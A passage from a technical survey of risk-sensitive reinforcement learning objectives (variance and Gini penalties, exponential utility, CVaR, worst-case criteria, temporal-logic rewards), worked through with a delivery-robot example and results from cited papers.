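where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of G. The proof takes a few lines. For any u ≥ 0, a return at least t below the mean makes (μ − G + u)² at least (t + u)². The average of that square is σ² + u², so the probability can be at most (σ² + u²)/(t + u)². Choosing u = σ²/t makes this bound as small as possible and gives the formula.

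For the short route, a crash means a return of 0, which is 9.9 below the mean. The bound is 0.99/(0.99 + 9.9²) = 0.01, which is the true crash probability. When only two returns are possible, the bound on the probability of the lower one is always exact, so it is exact for the long route too.

This gives the designer a usable test if a crashed run returns at most zero and the mean return μ is known. A variance of at most μ²/199 keeps the crash probability at or below 0.005. The long route passes, with a variance of 0.036 against a limit of 0.18. The short route fails, but so does the third route, whose variance is about fifty times its limit even though it never crashes. So the test can show that a policy is safe, but not that it is dangerous. The penalty does not guarantee that the variance stays within this limit, so the designer must check the trained policy or impose the limit as an explicit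 constraint.

### Why past luck changes the best action

Most planning and learning methods for MDPs use the Bellman recursion. It sets the value V(s) of a state, meaning the expected return from there on, equal to the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

The planner finds the best policy by working back from the end of the task and picking the action with the highest value in each state. This works because the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the agent got there.

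For a fixed policy, variance has a similar recursion, which goes back to work by Sobel in 1982:

σ²(s) = E[(r + γV(s′) − V(s))² + γ²σ²(s′)]

The first term is the variation due to randomness in the next step, and the second is the variation from later steps. Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can compute the values first and then the variances.

A variance penalty can lead an agent to turn down a certain reward. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives a two-step example. The agent tosses a coin that pays 0 or 1, then chooses between a certain 0 and a certain 1. If it always takes the 1, its total is 1 or 2, with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25. If it takes the 1 only after losing the toss, its total is always 1, with zero variance. Under the penalised objective, the second policy is better whenever λ is above 2.

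This policy gives up a free point in half of all runs. A planner working backwards would never find it, because at the second step alone, a certain 1 is better than a certain 0 at any λ. The agent refuses the point because of the other runs, where it lost the toss and can reach a return of only 1. An agent that reconsidered its plan after winning the toss would want to abandon it, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

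Piribauer and colleagues prove that this behaviour is general when rewards are never negative and every run eventually ends. Once an optimal agent has collected at least a certain amount of reward, K, it always minimises its expected future reward. K can be computed efficiently. In one of their examples, the agent reaches its last choice with 0 points with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8 and so on. It can then take one more point or decline it. Among rules of the form "take it if you have fewer than k points", k = 2 is best when λ = 1, so the agent declines a free point in a quarter of its runs.

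This behaviour can be dangerous as well as wasteful. Suppose a robot earns points for each delivery on a long shift, and a crash ends the shift. After a lucky morning, the theorem requires the robot to minimise further reward. The best way to do that may be to crash as soon as possible, unless the robot has a harmless way to stop earning just as quickly.

### How hard the best policy is to find

Mannor and Tsitsiklis also studied how hard it is to compute whether, in a task with a fixed number of steps, some policy has a mean return of at least m and a variance of at most v. Finding the highest mean return in an ordinary MDP takes polynomial time. Adding the variance condition makes the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. This holds for policies that may use the whole history, or just the time, the state and the reward collected so far. If the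 policy may use only the time and the state, the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays hard even when all the numbers are small. Both results still hold if policies may make random choices.

Even deciding whether any policy has zero variance is hard. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove this using a problem already known to be hard, deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. In their task, half of all episodes end immediately with a return of 0. In the rest, the agent goes through the list and chooses whether to add each number to its return or subtract it. The return has zero variance only if the additions and subtractions cancel exactly, so deciding whether such a policy exists would also solve the splitting problem.

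These are worst cases, and some tasks are easier. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an algorithm for tasks where rewards are whole numbers and the policy may use history and random choices. It decides whether a given mean return is possible with variance at most v, in time that grows polynomially with the largest reward. The algorithm includes the reward accumulated so far in the state, which turns the question into a linear program. They also show how to approximate the whole trade-off between mean and variance.

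Piribauer and colleagues drop the fixed number of steps and ask whether the best value of E[G] − λ·Var[G] reaches a given threshold. Deciding this is EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, even if P = NP. They can, however, find the policy with the least variance among those with the highest mean in polynomial time. But this version never lowers the mean reward to reduce variance, so the delivery robot would still take the short route out of the original three choices.

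### Algorithms that settle for less

Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, get round the failed recursion by replacing the true mean with a guess y. The average of (G − y)² is smallest when y equals the mean, and its value there is the variance. Maximising E[G] − λ·Var[G] is therefore the same as maximising

E[G − λ(G − y)²]

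over both the policy and y. With y fixed, this is the average of a known function of the total reward. If the state also records how far the reward so far falls short of y, the Bellman recursion works again. (Few risk-sensitive objectives avoid this enlargement of the state, exponential utility being one.) The algorithm finds the best policy for the current y, sets y to that policy's mean, and repeats.

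Xia and Yu prove that the algorithm converges to a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve. The delivery robot with the third route shows what this can mean. At λ = 0.11 the short route has the highest score, 9.79 against 9.0 for the third route. If the algorithm starts with the third route, it sets y = 20. Measured against that guess, the short route scores −1.4, since its returns are all far from 20, and the algorithm stays where it is. If it starts with the short route, it stays there too. (Here the owner would be glad of the first mistake.)

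The algorithm is guaranteed to reach the global optimum when the sets of states and actions are convex and the rewards and transitions are linear in the state and action. The problem of choosing investments over several periods meets these conditions. In a test with four periods and four securities, the algorithm reached the known solution from all five starting guesses. It also found the global optimum in a queueing problem, but only local optima in an inventory problem.

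Penalising single-step variance makes the computation easier, which helps explain its appeal. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Ma, 2023) considers tasks that never end and measures the variance of rewards around their long-run average. If a fixed number y replaces that average, each step's contribution depends only on that step, so the state needs no record of past reward. The algorithm solves a series of ordinary MDPs, discards policies that cannot be best, and reaches the global optimum.

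These methods assume a known model of the environment. An agent that learns from experience must also estimate the variance, usually with a second neural network trained alongside the one that estimates values. Panda and colleagues use fluctuations in the learned values as a stand-in for the variance of the return, so they need no second network. In a case study on manufacturing superconductors, one version cut the standard deviation of the return by 63 per cent. They also prove that their algorithms converge, but the proof assumes only that the variance estimate stays bounded, not that it is correct. It therefore does not establish that the resulting policy is the best one under E[G] − λ·Var[G], or that its variance is below any stated level.

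### Gini deviation

Luo and colleagues propose replacing the variance with the Gini deviation, half the average gap between the returns of two independent runs:

D[G] = ½E|G₁ − G₂|

For two independent returns G₁ and G₂ from the same policy, D is ½E[|G₁ − G₂|], while variance squares the gap, giving ½E[(G₁ − G₂)²]. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies D by 10, so changing the units of reward doesn't change the best policy, as it can with a variance penalty. Because D doesn't square the gap, a few very large returns also have less influence on the agent's estimates during learning.

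A small D limits the probability of returns far below the mean, much as a small variance does. The average shortfall below the mean, counting runs above the mean as zero, is at most D, so P(G ≤ μ − t) ≤ D/t. On the short route, D is 0.099 and a crash is 9.9 below the mean, so the bound on the probability of a crash is 0.099/9.9 = 0.01, which is again exact.

Good surprises still count against a policy. The third route has D = 5, so the agent prefers the short route, despite its crashes, once λ passes about 2.06. When λ is between 0 and 1, however, the agent never rejects a route that is better in every case. E[G] − D[G] is the average return of the worse of two independent runs, so in this range the objective is a blend of that average and the ordinary mean, and neither can fall when a policy's outcomes improve. But the robot doesn't leave the short route for the long one until λ reaches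 42, so if those are the only two routes, a λ between 0 and 1 has no effect on the crash rate.

Luo and colleagues' experiments mainly test how easily an agent learns under each objective. In their maze, the shorter path crosses a square that gives a random reward of −15, −1 or 13, with the same average as any other step, and a longer path avoids that square. With a goal reward of 20, an agent trained on the variance of the return learned the longer path well. When they raised the goal reward to 40, all three methods based on that variance got worse, although the best risk-averse path and its variance had not changed. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the squared returns in the learning updates. A method based on single-step variance found the longer path with a goal reward of 20 but failed at 40, while the Gini method worked at both.

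The contrast was sharper in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, where landing on the right-hand side added large random rewards averaging zero. None of the variance-based methods learned to land reliably. The Gini agent earned about as much as one trained without regard to risk and landed on the left more often. In three simulated robot tasks with a noisy region, the Gini agent earned more than the methods based on return variance and spent less time in the noise. The single-step method also learned to avoid the noise in these tasks but failed in two variants where the noise faded as the robot moved forward.

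The Gini method needs many runs for each update, which Luo and colleagues call its main limitation. In all these tests, the risk was random noise that the experimenters had added to the reward. No test included an accident that caused harm without also changing the return, so the tests don't show whether a steadier return would mean fewer accidents.

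## Exponential utilities and other objectives that weight bad outcomes

Unlike variance, an exponential can weight bad surprises more heavily than good ones. With β above 0, exp(−βG) is tiny when the return G is high and grows quickly as G falls, so its average depends mostly on the worst runs. An agent with an exponential utility maximises

J_β = −(1/β)·log E[exp(−βG)]

The logarithm and the factor 1/β convert the average back into units of reward, so a guaranteed return of 7 has a J_β of 7. Recent papers usually call J_β the entropic risk measure. J_β approaches the ordinary mean as β approaches 0, and a larger β means more aversion to risk. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, remark that there is no consensus on the sign of β. They make it positive for caution, while Granados and Pacheco (2026), in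 *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, make it negative. Here β is always positive for caution, whatever the source's convention.

Expanding the logarithm for small β gives

J_β = E[G] − (β/2)·Var[G] + (β²/6)·E[(G − E[G])³] − …

The first two terms are a variance penalty with λ = β/2. The third is positive when the large surprises are mostly good and negative when they are mostly bad, so it begins to correct the variance penalty's main fault. If G has a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero. (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, print the normal case without the half, which is a slip.)

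In general, no Markovian reward ranks policies the same way J_β does, so a designer cannot obtain this objective by adding a penalty to each step's reward.

### The delivery robot never waits

For the robot's three choices, E[exp(−βG)] is

short route: 0.01 + 0.99·exp(−10β)

long route: 0.001 + 0.999·exp(−6β)

wait: 1

The lowest of these gives the highest J_β.

| β | J_β, short route | J_β, long route | J_β, wait |
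|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.83 | 5.99 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8.19 | 5.96 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.60 | 5.66 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 1.38 | 0 |

The best choice changes from the short route to the long one at a β of about 0.78. The expansion does not give a usable estimate of this value. With the variance penalty, the switch came at λ = 4.1, which corresponds to β = 8.2, more than ten times too high.

No value of β makes the robot wait. Waiting earns 0, the same as a crashed trip, so J_β is higher for any route that has some chance of success. Adding a crash penalty changes this, as it did for variance. With k = 100, the robot takes the long route once β passes about 0.022 and waits once β passes about 0.057.

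The exponential objective avoids the variance penalty's worst flaw. The third route, which never crashes and has a return of 10 or 30, has a J_β of at least 10 at every β, so it always ranks above the short route. More generally, improving any outcome of a policy can only raise its J_β.

The exponential utility shares two faults with the crash penalty. The mixture of routes that exactly meets the owner's limit is optimal only at the switching value of β, and making the short route safer can lead the robot to break the limit. For example, at β = 0.8, cutting the short route's crash probability to 0.006 raises the switching value to about 0.88, so the robot returns to the short route and breaks the limit.

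### Why planning backwards works

Under an exponential utility, unlike a variance penalty, past luck does not change the best action, because the exponential turns sums into products:

exp(−β(r₀ + r₁ + r₂)) = exp(−βr₀)·exp(−βr₁)·exp(−βr₂)

Reward already collected multiplies the expected exponential utility of every possible continuation by the same factor, so it cannot change which continuation is best. In Mannor and Tsitsiklis's coin-toss task, an agent maximising J_β takes the certain reward of 1 whether it won or lost the toss.

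Howard and Matheson used this property in 1972 to give a recursion for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. If V_h(s) is the best J_β available from state s at step h, then

V_h(s) = max over a of −(1/β)·log E[exp(−β(r + V_{h+1}(s′)))]

As in an ordinary MDP, the planner works back from the last step.

Marthe and colleagues asked which other objectives can be optimised this way in tasks with finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of steps and no discounting. The planner may keep the whole distribution of future returns for every state, step and action, and it picks the action whose distribution scores highest. They also assume that the objective is continuous, meaning that a small change in the distribution of returns, measured by the Wasserstein distance (roughly how far probability has to move), changes the score only slightly. Under these conditions, the only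 objectives that this procedure always optimises exactly are the mean, the exponential utilities and rescalings of these that rank policies the same way.

The proof rests on two properties. The first, independence, is that if one distribution of returns is better than another, mixing both with the same third distribution must not reverse the order. Without it, the best action in one state would depend on what happens in states the agent might have reached instead. By a classic theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a continuous objective with this property ranks distributions by the average of some function u(G). The second property is that adding a constant to every return must not reverse the order, or the best action would depend on past reward. Shifting u by a constant c must then leave its ranking intact, which requires

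u(x + c) = a(c)·u(x) + b(c)

with a(c) above 0. Among continuous increasing functions, only linear and exponential ones satisfy this for every c.

The theorem limits what distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the whole distribution of returns instead of only the mean, can achieve. Marthe and colleagues point out that learning the distribution doesn't enlarge the set of objectives that planning can optimise exactly. It can still help in practice, for instance by making training more stable.

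### Discounting wears the caution away

With discounting, the reward at step h enters the exponential as βγʰr. From step h onward, the agent maximises the exponential utility of its remaining return with a risk weight of βγʰ, which shrinks at every step. Suppose the delivery robot makes an endless series of trips, a crash ends only the trip it happens on, β = 1 and γ = 0.9. The weights for successive trips are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, so the robot takes the long route three times and the short route on every later trip. The best policy depends on the time even though the roads stay the same.

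One response is to accept a time-dependent policy and compute it with a different weight for each step, a method Chung and Sobel published in 1987. The other is to change the objective so that it applies the same risk weight afresh at every step:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (γ/β)·log E[exp(−βV(s′))] }

This recursive objective always has an optimal policy that does not depend on the time step. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, regard applying risk recursively and applying it to the whole return as different modelling choices. Risk over the whole return is easier to interpret, but it may let the agent enter dangerous states as long as the whole run looks acceptable. The recursive version discourages entering such states at every step, which can be too cautious for some tasks.

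Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, give an example with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.1. A safe action pays nothing and changes nothing. A risky one pays 1 point but has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a state that loses 10 points at every step for ever. The risk-neutral values are 0.917 for the risky action and 0.826 for the safe one, so plain reward maximisation takes the risk. Under the recursive objective the values are −47.59 and 0, and the agent stays safe permanently. Under the whole-return version it would start out safe and eventually gamble, once βγʰ was small enough. (Thoppe and colleagues treat the two versions as the same. They agree only in special cases, because the γth power of an average is generally not the average of the γth powers.)

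### From a score to a probability

A high J_β limits the probability of a low return. For any threshold z, the quantity exp(β(z − G)) is at least 1 whenever G ≤ z, and it is positive otherwise. Its average is therefore at least the probability that G ≤ z, so

P(G ≤ z) ≤ exp(−β(J_β − z))

This is the Chernoff bound. If a crashed run returns at most 0, the delivery owner can set z = 0 and conclude that any policy with J_β of at least log(200)/β, or about 5.3/β, crashes at most 5 times per 1,000 trips. At β = 1, the long route passes this test with a J_β of 5.66, while the short route fails with 4.60. The third route also passes, although it failed the corresponding test for variance. Waiting never crashes, but it fails the test because its return is also 0.

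Since the agent maximises J_β, if any policy reaches the pass mark, the optimal policy does too. The variance penalty offers no equivalent guarantee. But this guarantee depends on β being high enough. At β = 0.8 the pass mark is 6.6, which neither of the original routes reaches, so the bound gives no guarantee even though the robot already takes the long route.

Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the bound to keep a system out of unsafe states. They first train a backup policy whose only aim is to minimise a cost that is high in unsafe states. Let C(s) be its expected future cost from state s, and choose a level L low enough that every state with C(s) ≤ L is safe. If, from every such state,

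(1/β)·log E[exp(β·C(s′))] ≤ ℓ

for some ℓ below L, then the chance of leaving the region in one step is at most exp(−β(L − ℓ)). With β = 3 and a margin of 2 between ℓ and L, that is 0.25 per cent. The guarantee is for each step, so it weakens over a run: after 100 steps it promises only a 78 per cent chance of having stayed inside throughout.

A filter replaces the action proposed by the main, reward-seeking policy with the nearest one that satisfies the condition. The exponential then serves as an explicit constraint instead of an objective. A larger β makes the constraint stricter, and beyond some critical value no action satisfies it, which control engineers call neurotic breakdown.

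Lederer and colleagues tested the filter on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, with a speed limit of 2 and some uncertainty about the robot's mass. Raising β reduced both the violations and the reward. Some violations remained because they enforced the condition with a fixed penalty so that the robot could recover after breaking it.

The exponential can also represent safety exactly. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, start from the probability of staying in a safe set for n steps. If d(s) is the chance that the next state is safe, that probability is the average of the product d(s₀)·d(s₁)·…, taken over runs in which every transition is conditioned on staying safe. A product is the exponential of a sum of logarithms, so maximising it is an exponential-utility problem with log d(s) as the reward. There is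 no β to tune. (Formally β is −1, the sign for risk-seeking, but here the exponential only turns logarithms back into probabilities.)

Their algorithm learns one controller for safety and another for the task. They tested it in a 5 × 5 grid with three hazardous cells and in a simplified car-driving task, with 100 random seeds each. In both, the final policies had a violation probability of zero, while two earlier methods often violated the limit and reached the goal less reliably. But in these tests the safety controller could always choose a "shield" mode that blocked unsafe moves, and the proof also requires a protective action in every state. The proof covers only the policy that training converges to, not training itself or a policy from a run that stopped early.

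### A worst case over nearby models

J_β also measures how well a policy holds up if the model of the environment is wrong. Let P be the distribution of runs under the designer's model and Q the distribution under some other model. The relative entropy KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)] measures how far Q is from P, and is zero only when they are equal. Then

J_β = min over Q of { E_Q[G] + (1/β)·KL(Q‖P) }

To see why, define a distribution Q* that reweights each run in proportion to exp(−βG), so that bad runs become more likely. Substituting it into the definition of relative entropy gives, for any Q,

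E_Q[G] + (1/β)·KL(Q‖P) = J_β + (1/β)·KL(Q‖Q*)

The last term is never negative and is zero when Q = Q*, so the minimum is J_β. Maximising J_β therefore amounts to planning against an opponent who may change the environment but incurs a penalty for every departure from the model. A larger β reduces this penalty. At β = 0.78, the opponent sets the crash probability to about 96 per cent on the short route and 10 per cent on the long one.

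It follows that the expected return under any other model Q is at least J_β − KL(Q‖P)/β. Suppose β = 1 and the long route's true crash probability is 3.75 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The relative entropy KL(Q‖P) is then about 0.1, so the lower bound on the average return is 5.56 points a trip, and the true average is 5.78. But the robot now crashes 37.5 times per 1,000 trips, more than seven times the owner's limit, because the bound restricts crashes only as far as they reduce the expected return.

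It also cannot protect against a hazard to which the designer's model gives zero probability, because any model in which that hazard occurs has infinite relative entropy, and the opponent can never choose such a model.

### Choosing β and learning from experience

β is measured in units of one over reward. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, the delivery robot's switching value drops from 0.78 to 0.078. Nothing in the requirement "at most 5 crashes per 1,000 trips" suggests either number. The Chernoff test narrows the choice a little, since a policy can pass it only if β is at least 5.3 divided by the highest possible return.

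When the agent has to learn from experience, the exponential causes numerical problems. At β = 1, a run with a return of 500 contributes exp(−500), or about 10⁻²¹⁷, which is too small for the number format most neural networks use. Granados and Pacheco trained a network to predict these exponentials in CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. The network's predictions and gradients were almost zero in the cautious settings, which made learning unstable, and became extremely large in the risk-seeking settings. Only one of the four values of β they tried produced an optimal policy.

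To fix this, they have the network output the logarithm of the exponential, and they rescale and clip the gradients. All four values then worked in CartPole. They also tested the method on three simulated robots, adding noise to the reward in part of each environment, as Luo and colleagues had done. The agent largely avoided the noisy region and earned about as much as agents trained with other risk measures. It beat an earlier exponential method in every task. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that instability may return in other settings, and that β still needs tuning for each task. Like the Gini deviation experiments, these measured exposure to noise, not accidents.

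The problem also occurs without neural networks. Granados and Pacheco trained agents on a 10 × 10 grid beside a cliff, storing a separate value for every state and action. Cautious agents learned to take a longer path away from the edge, but at β = 10 the values exploded and the agent never reached its destination.

A subtler difficulty is that the recursion contains the logarithm of an average. An agent sees only one next state at a time, and averaging the logarithms of these samples doesn't give the logarithm of their average, so simply adapting the usual update gives biased values. Thoppe and colleagues offer two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience. One keeps a separate, faster-moving estimate of the average inside the logarithm. The other learns the exponentials directly and takes the logarithm at the end. They prove that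 both converge for discounted tasks with finitely many states and actions, and they give a rate of convergence for the first. Convergence guarantees that the learner finds the best policy under the recursive objective, but whether that policy is safe enough still depends on β.

Convergence may also take an enormous amount of experience. Mortensen and Talebi consider an agent with a simulator that it can query for any state and action, and rewards between 0 and 1. With S states and A actions, they prove that in the worst case any algorithm needs on the order of

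S·A/(ε²β²) · exp(β/(1 − γ))

samples to find a policy within ε of the best under the recursive objective, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the risk-neutral case the corresponding figure is S·A/(ε²(1 − γ)³), with no exponential. With γ = 0.99, the exponential factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 3 × 10⁴³ at β = 1.

The guarantee for their own algorithm had twice the exponent, exp(2β/(1 − γ)). In October 2026 Bahrami and colleagues analysed the same algorithm more tightly and removed the factor of two, so the remaining gap between the sufficient and necessary numbers of samples is only polynomial in 1/(1 − γ). Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, closed a similar gap for agents that learn from complete runs of H steps, without discounting. The number of runs grows as exp(β·G_max), where G_max is the largest return any run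 can have, whereas the best earlier guarantee grew as exp(2βH). Because G_max is at most H, the new rate can be far below exp(βH) when rewards are sparse. For H = 100 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor falls from about 500 million to at most about 22,000.

The exponential growth comes from rare failures. In Essakine and Vernade's hardest tasks, a run fails with a probability of about exp(−βH), but failures weigh so heavily in the average that they determine which policy is best. The agent therefore has to see enough of them to estimate their probability. A more risk-averse objective may require more runs to observe the failures the agent is supposed to avoid, which is awkward for a designer worried about accidents.

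### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean return over the worst fraction α of runs. With α = 0.05, for example, it averages the worst 5 per cent. Because α is a share of runs, it is much easier to explain than β.

For the delivery robot, the worst 5 per cent of short-route trips are the 1 per cent that crash and another 4 per cent that earn 10, so their mean is 8. The worst 5 per cent of long-route trips have a mean of 5.88. As α shrinks, crashes make up more of the tail, and the long route becomes the better choice when α falls below about 0.0235. At α = 0.005, the short route scores 0 and the long route scores 4.8.

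Setting α to the permitted crash rate, here 0.005, guarantees that the optimal policy's crash rate is below the owner's limit. If a crashed trip returns at most 0 and a policy crashes on at least 5 trips in 1,000, its worst 0.5 per cent of trips all return 0 or less, so its CVaR cannot be positive. The long route has a positive CVaR, so the best policy must have one too, which puts its crash rate below the limit. At α = 0.001 or below, though, both routes and waiting score 0, and the objective no longer distinguishes between them.

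CVaR does not have the independence property, so planning backwards from state to state fails. At α = 0.02, for example, the robot prefers the long route. Suppose that on half of all days it instead gets a different job that always pays 10 points. The worst 2 per cent of all days are then the worst 4 per cent of delivery days, for which the short route averages 7.5 points and the long route 5.85. The robot should switch to the short route on delivery days because of what happens on the other days.

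The way round this is to rewrite CVaR as

CVaR_α = max over z of { z − (1/α)·E[max(z − G, 0)] }

For a fixed target z, the agent only needs to minimise its average shortfall below z. Because z is the same for the whole policy, it provides the necessary information about other branches. But the shortfall depends on the total return, and an agent that has already earned more than z can take risks that an agent far below z cannot. The state must therefore record the reward collected so far, as in Xia and Yu's method for variance. The planner can then solve the problem for each z and pick the best z.

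Bäuerle and Ott introduced this method in 2011. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) call the record "stock" and combine the method with distributional planning to cover a wider class of objectives. The method does not contradict the theorem on exponential utilities, which concerns policies that depend only on the original state and the time. It adds a continuous variable to the state, which greatly increases the computation required.

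Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, propose a cheaper approximation. They call β "hard-to-interpret" and avoid choosing it. Their method computes the optimal policies for all values of β, which is efficient because each one needs only the ordinary state, and then picks whichever scores best on CVaR or on the probability of falling below a threshold. For the delivery robot the list has two entries, the short route and the long one, and the owner could simply check the crash rate of each. (Designers also use CVaR as an explicit limit on cost.)

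### The worst possible return

As β grows without bound, or as α shrinks to zero, only the worst possible return still counts. This is Heger's worst-case criterion. It needs no probabilities, only a list of what can happen, and the planner can work backwards without a record of past reward, even with discounting:

V(s) = max over a of min over possible s′ of { r + γV(s′) }

(The theorem of Marthe, Garivier and Vernade does not exclude this, because the minimum is not continuous. Moving a tiny probability to a terrible outcome changes it completely.)

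The criterion guarantees that no run of the best policy returns less than the value the planner computed. If every run that includes an accident returns less than that value, the best policy never has an accident. With the current rewards, however, the criterion can't choose between the delivery robot's options, because the worst return is 0 for the short route, the long route and waiting at the depot. Adding any crash penalty, however small, makes waiting at the depot the best choice, and the robot then stays there however large the reward for deliveries.

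## Goals written in temporal logic and turned into rewards

The objectives so far all combine scores that the designer gives to individual steps. Linear temporal logic (LTL) instead lets the designer state the task as a condition on the whole run, such as "deliver the parcel, and never crash". Each run either satisfies the condition or doesn't, and the agent maximises the probability of satisfying it. This is another implicit encoding, and *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) contrasts it with constrained MDPs.

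Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for verifying computer systems. Researchers brought it into reinforcement learning to spare designers the difficult work of encoding behaviour in a reward function, according to *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021).

### Statements about a whole run

A formula consists of propositions and operators. Propositions are statements, such as "crashed", that are true or false at each step. The operators are "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and four that refer to time.

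| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X φ | φ is true at the next step |
| G φ | φ is true now and at every later step ("always") |
| F φ | φ is true now or at some later step ("eventually") |
| φ U ψ | ψ becomes true at some point, and φ is true until then |

Operators can be nested. G F charged means that the robot is fully charged infinitely often. F G upright, which Yang and colleagues use for swinging up a pendulum, means that the pendulum eventually becomes upright and stays upright forever.

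A formula is written in terms of propositions, so a labelling function L connects it to the MDP by listing the propositions that are true in each state. Applying L to each state in a run gives a sequence of labels, and the formula is either true or false of that sequence. Some versions label transitions instead of states, so that a formula can also forbid a particular action.

A safety property, such as G ¬crashed, requires that nothing bad ever happens. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at a specific step and can't be repaired later. But no finite part of a run can prove that the property will always hold. A liveness property, such as F delivered, requires that something good eventually happens. A single delivery satisfies F delivered, but no finite part of a run without one can prove that the parcel will never arrive. A finite part of a run can neither prove nor refute G F charged,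 which requires the agent to be charged infinitely often. This affects learning because an agent only ever sees finite parts of runs.

### From formula to reward

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a recipe common to most work in this area. For "deliver, and never crash", the formula is

F delivered ∧ G ¬crashed

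The recipe begins by translating the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels one step at a time and changes its own state accordingly. This formula needs three states:

- pending: no delivery yet and no crash
- done: a delivery and no crash
- failed: a crash

A delivery moves the automaton from pending to done. A crash moves it from either of these to failed, and it never leaves. The transitions that keep it in done are the accepting ones. A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton makes accepting transitions infinitely often, which is known as the Büchi condition. (When a trip is over, its last state simply repeats for ever.)

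Next, the designer combines the automaton with the MDP. A state of this product is a pair (s, q), where s is the state of the environment and q is the state of the automaton. The environment behaves as before, and q follows from the labels:

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ is where the automaton goes from q on reading L(s′), and 0 otherwise

The learning program does not need the whole product built in advance, because it can track q while the agent acts, even if the transition probabilities are unknown.

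The designer then gives accepting transitions a positive reward and all others zero, and runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the product. The automaton is known from the start, so the labels that make success impossible are known too. Hasanbeig and colleagues point out that an agent can use these labels to recognise a fatal event before experiencing one.

The automaton supplies the memory that a Markovian reward lacks. For example, if a robot should earn points for a delivery only when it ran no red lights on the way, the automaton's state q can record whether it ran any.

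Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, prove that some goals need this memory. In their example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step it can stay at home or drive to the station, from which it returns home. Suppose the agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless run. Any run that satisfies the goal ends with the car at home for ever, so its average is the reward for staying at home. A car that never leaves home has the same average, so no Markovian reward can separate the two, even if the designer knows every transition probability. If the agent has a memory with the states "no visits", "one visit" and "more than one", the designer can solve the problem by giving a reward of 1 per step in the "one visit" state and 0 otherwise.

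### Reward machines

That memory and its reward rule together form a reward machine. It has a finite set of memory states U, a starting state u₀, a rule δ_u that updates the memory after each step, and a rule δ_r that sets the reward based on the memory and the step. The red-light rule needs only two memory states, "clean" and "offence". Each trip starts in "clean", and running a red light changes the state to "offence". A delivery earns 10 points if the state is still "clean" and none otherwise.

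A designer can write a reward machine directly, without a formula, and choose any reward values. This is convenient for tasks with several stages, but it brings back the difficulty of choosing the right values. The machine's memory lets the designer express a condition, but the values still determine whether the best policy satisfies it. If a delivery after an offence earns 4 points instead of none, the robot may well run the light when it is short of time.

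### Scoring the degree of satisfaction

An agent rewarded only for satisfying a formula may learn slowly, because it can go a long time without earning the reward. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish automaton-based rewards from those based on the formula's robustness, a number that measures how well a run satisfies the formula or how badly it violates it. If the rule is to stay at least 1 metre from people, the score at each step is the distance in metres minus 1. "Always" takes the lowest score in the run, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of its two parts. A positive final score means that the run satisfies the formula. A near miss scores higher than a collision, so the agent can be rewarded for improving before it satisfies the rule.

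The lowest score in a run is not a Markovian reward either, because it depends on the run's whole history. Berducci and Grosu (2022) note in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that earlier methods compute this score over complete or truncated runs.

More seriously for safety, maximising the average degree of satisfaction differs from maximising the probability of satisfaction. Suppose that on one route the robot always stays 1.2 metres from the nearest person, which scores 0.2. On another, it stays 3 metres away in 99 runs out of 100 and hits somebody in the other, which scores 2 or −1 and averages 1.97. An agent that maximises the average score takes the second route, although the first never breaks the rule.

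Berducci and Grosu also object to treating a whole task as one formula. In their example, a cart balancing a pole must reach a target beyond a hanging obstacle. The pole must not fall or hit the obstacle, the cart must stay on its track, and the pole should stay nearly upright for comfort. But the cart can pass under the obstacle only by tilting the pole. If all the requirements were joined by "and", every run that reached the target would count as a failure. Berducci and Grosu instead rank safety above reaching the target and the target above comfort, so a run can succeed however uncomfortable it was. Their method turns this ranking into a reward and a set of separate costs with limits, so it partly relies on explicit constraints.

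### The delivery robot on one trip and for ever

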